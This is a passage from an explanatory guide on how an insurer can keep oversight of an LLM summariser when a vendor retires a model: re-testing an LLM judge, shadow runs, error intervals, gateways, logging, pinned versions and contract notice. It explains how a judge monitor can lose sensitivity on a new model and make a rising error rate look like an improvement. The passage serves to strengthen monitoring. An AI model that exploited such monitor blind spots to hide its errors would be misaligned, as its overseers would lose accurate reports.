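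A bigger problem in the inventory is that the LLM judge for all three models comes from the same vendor as the old summariser. The insurer therefore replaces the judge first, while the old summariser is still running. Most of the evidence for this step already exists, because people have labelled outputs from all three models. The insurer still has to run the new judge on those outputs and calculate its error rate for each model. The charts for letters and staff answers also need a new starting point, even though the models that write those letters and answers haven't changed.

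Before the old summariser is shut down, the insurer also stores several of its answers to each fixed test prompt, because it can't get any more afterwards.

In the third week, the insurer runs the fixed prompts through two candidate models, one recommended by its current vendor and one from another vendor. It reuses the existing prompts and pass marks, so only the answers are new. A vendor's recommendation of its own newer model is a reason to test that model, but not evidence of how well it would write the insurer's summaries.

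The better candidate then runs alongside the old model for three weeks on copies of about 4,600 live requests. People label both models' answers to a random 1,000 of them, which takes 67 hours at two minutes an answer. The old model gets 20 wrong and the new one 18. The requests and the definition of a wrong summary carry over from the old model, but the new model's failure rate of 1.8% and the judge's error rates on its summaries are new measurements.

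The 95% interval for the new model's failure rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.8%, which is within the board's ceiling of 3%, but two fewer failures don't show that it is better than the old model. If none of the 1,000 summaries omitted a cancer diagnosis, then by the rule of three the new model could still omit one in up to 0.3% of cases, or 60 summaries a quarter. The person at the insurer who approved the old model has to decide whether that uncertainty is acceptable or whether people should check every summary that concerns cancer. They must also find out whether the switch triggers any legal step, such as a new assessment.

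If the insurer goes ahead, it moves traffic to the new model in steps over four weeks and keeps the old model in reserve for the last three. If the new model exceeds its limits, the insurer can switch back. The old baseline is then still useful, provided a change test shows the old model hasn't changed and the mix of requests is similar.

After the shutdown date, the insurer can't go back. It can use another model it has already tested on summaries, or have people write the summaries. Kellogg and colleagues warn that relying on LLMs can erode professionals' skills and make it hard to take a failing model offline, and they suggest requiring regular practice without AI. The insurer would also need enough staff. If a summary takes 15 minutes by hand, 20,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about ten full-time employees for the quarter.

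This schedule takes 13 weeks, or 91 of the 92 days, and leaves no time to try again if both candidates fail. With Cursor's 76 days, the insurer would have to cut 15 days, either by keeping the old model in reserve for less than a week or by shortening the testing. With the 15 days that ChatGPT users got for GPT-4o, it could finish little more than the inventory.

### Gateways and common logs

A *gateway* is a program that all of an organisation's calls to models pass through. The insurer can use it to keep one log, apply the same output monitor to every answer, and send copies of live requests to a second model. To switch vendors, the insurer changes the address in one place.

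A gateway covers only the calls that go through it. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that Cursor's customers could connect their own OpenAI accounts for chat and some agent tasks, but not for autocomplete, background agents or the command-line version. An employer that sent its own account's traffic through a gateway would therefore have missed everything else its programmers did in Cursor.

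Gateways can make switching too easy as well. Some deployers set theirs to send requests to a second vendor whenever the first is unavailable. If nobody has tested the second model, customers receive answers from a model with no baseline, perhaps only for an hour and without anyone noticing. When another company runs the gateway, that company is also a supplier and can change its terms. A model vendor may also restrict requests that come through the gateway, as OpenAI did with OpenRouter.

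A common log format makes records from different vendors comparable. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, has conventions for generative AI that use the same field names for every vendor. They include separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered, which helps when the requested name is an alias. In medicine, Kellogg and colleagues recommend wider use of MedLog, a protocol for logging each clinical use of AI. They argue that with standard logs, hospitals that use the same LLM could monitor it together without sharing their data.

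Fields with the same name can still hold different data. Vendors divide text into tokens differently, so a rule that flags inputs above 6,000 tokens would start flagging files at a greater length with one model than with another. The field that records which model answered contains the name the vendor reports, which may not identify a single version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats, it left the version in its Work and Codex products unchanged, so one name covered two versions.

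### Pinned versions and contractual notice

*Pinning* means asking for a specific version instead of an alias that the vendor can reassign to a newer one. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT, users who had selected "Latest" moved to it, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that version. Pinning gives a deployer time to test a new version before moving to it, but it doesn't stop the vendor from changing its serving software or shutting the pinned version down. The pinned version also may not always be used, because ChatGPT can continue with another available model once a user reaches a limit.

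When a pinned version on OpenAI's API shuts down, requests fail with an error. This interrupts the service, but it is safer for oversight than an automatic replacement because nobody can mistake an error for a summary. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, so the deployer's gateway could check them daily and alert someone months ahead.

The same model may stay available longer on another host. In an automatically generated answer on its support forum, Microsoft (2026) gave 5 February 2027 as the retirement date for GPT-5 on its Azure cloud, eight weeks after OpenAI's date. The answer dates from March and may be wrong or out of date, so a deployer would have to confirm it. Moving to another host would allow more time for testing, but the host's serving settings and filters may differ, so the insurer should repeat its fixed prompts there.

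A vendor can promise more in a contract than in a published policy. The insurer could ask for at least 13 weeks' notice, access to the old version during that period, warning of changes to filters or serving settings, and a right to export its logs. It should also ask what happens if either company changes hands. Cursor's customers had no part in the contract between Cursor and OpenAI, and the longest notice that contract allowed was a little under 11 weeks. An insurer that buys software built on someone else's model is in the same position, and can only ask the software company to pass on whatever notice it gets.

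### Claims that governance is model-agnostic

Companies that sell gateways, monitoring software or access to many models benefit when customers believe that oversight moves easily between vendors. Grok Build, for instance, has a stated commitment to supporting third-party models so that users can choose. Its owner also makes models. According to International Business Times, Cursor's chief executive regarded OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure" before the takeover.

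When a product offers a choice of models, the buyer knows only that it can call them. Popular AI (2026) argues in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that prompts, rules and tests that work only with one vendor on one platform don't make a portable system. Even if the tests are portable, the monitor may be less accurate on the new model's answers. A buyer can ask the seller for the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate on models from at least two vendors, measured at the same threshold and against human labels for each model's answers. Without those figures, the buyer can take "model-agnostic" to mean only that the software will run after a switch.

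### When the chart looks continuous

Critics of a single stream are right to worry that it can hide a rise in errors after a switch. Suppose the insurer skips the labelling and points its gateway at the new summariser. The true share of wrong summaries rises from 2% to 3%, or from 400 to 600 a quarter. The judge caught 80% of the old model's errors but catches only 50% of the new one's, with no false flags in either case. The error rate on the chart therefore falls from 1.6% to 1.5%. The board sees an unbroken line and a small improvement, although errors have risen by half and nobody has tested the judge's accuracy on the new model.

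A separate chart for the new model would have started empty, and the board would have had to ask why. An insurer that had lost an activation probe would also have known at once that it had no replacement. On this view, the inconvenience of model-specific monitoring is useful because it forces someone to collect new evidence.

Supporters of a common measure reply that a lapse is visible only if something stays fixed across the switch. If the insurer adopted the new vendor's own quality score along with its model, it could not compare results from before and after, because the two scores would be in different units. If people applied one definition of a wrong summary to a random sample every quarter, the insurer could see that the number of errors they found had risen while the judge's rate had fallen.

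Both arguments are right about the example because they concern different measures. The definition of a wrong summary stays fixed, but the judge's flag rate depends on which model's summaries it reads. The human count can reveal the lapse if the sample is large enough. With 1,000 labels before the switch and 1,000 after, the insurer would expect 20 failures and then 30, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors. With 2,000 each time, it would expect 40 and then 60, a difference of about 2.0 standard errors, but this takes 67 hours of reading a quarter. Many deployers won't pay for that much reading, so a rise of this size could go unnoticed for several quarters.

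The insurer can make the chart less misleading with very little work. It can break the line on the day of the switch, leave the new model's part blank until people have labelled the first sample, and print beside each rate the model version and the date someone last checked the judge against human labels.
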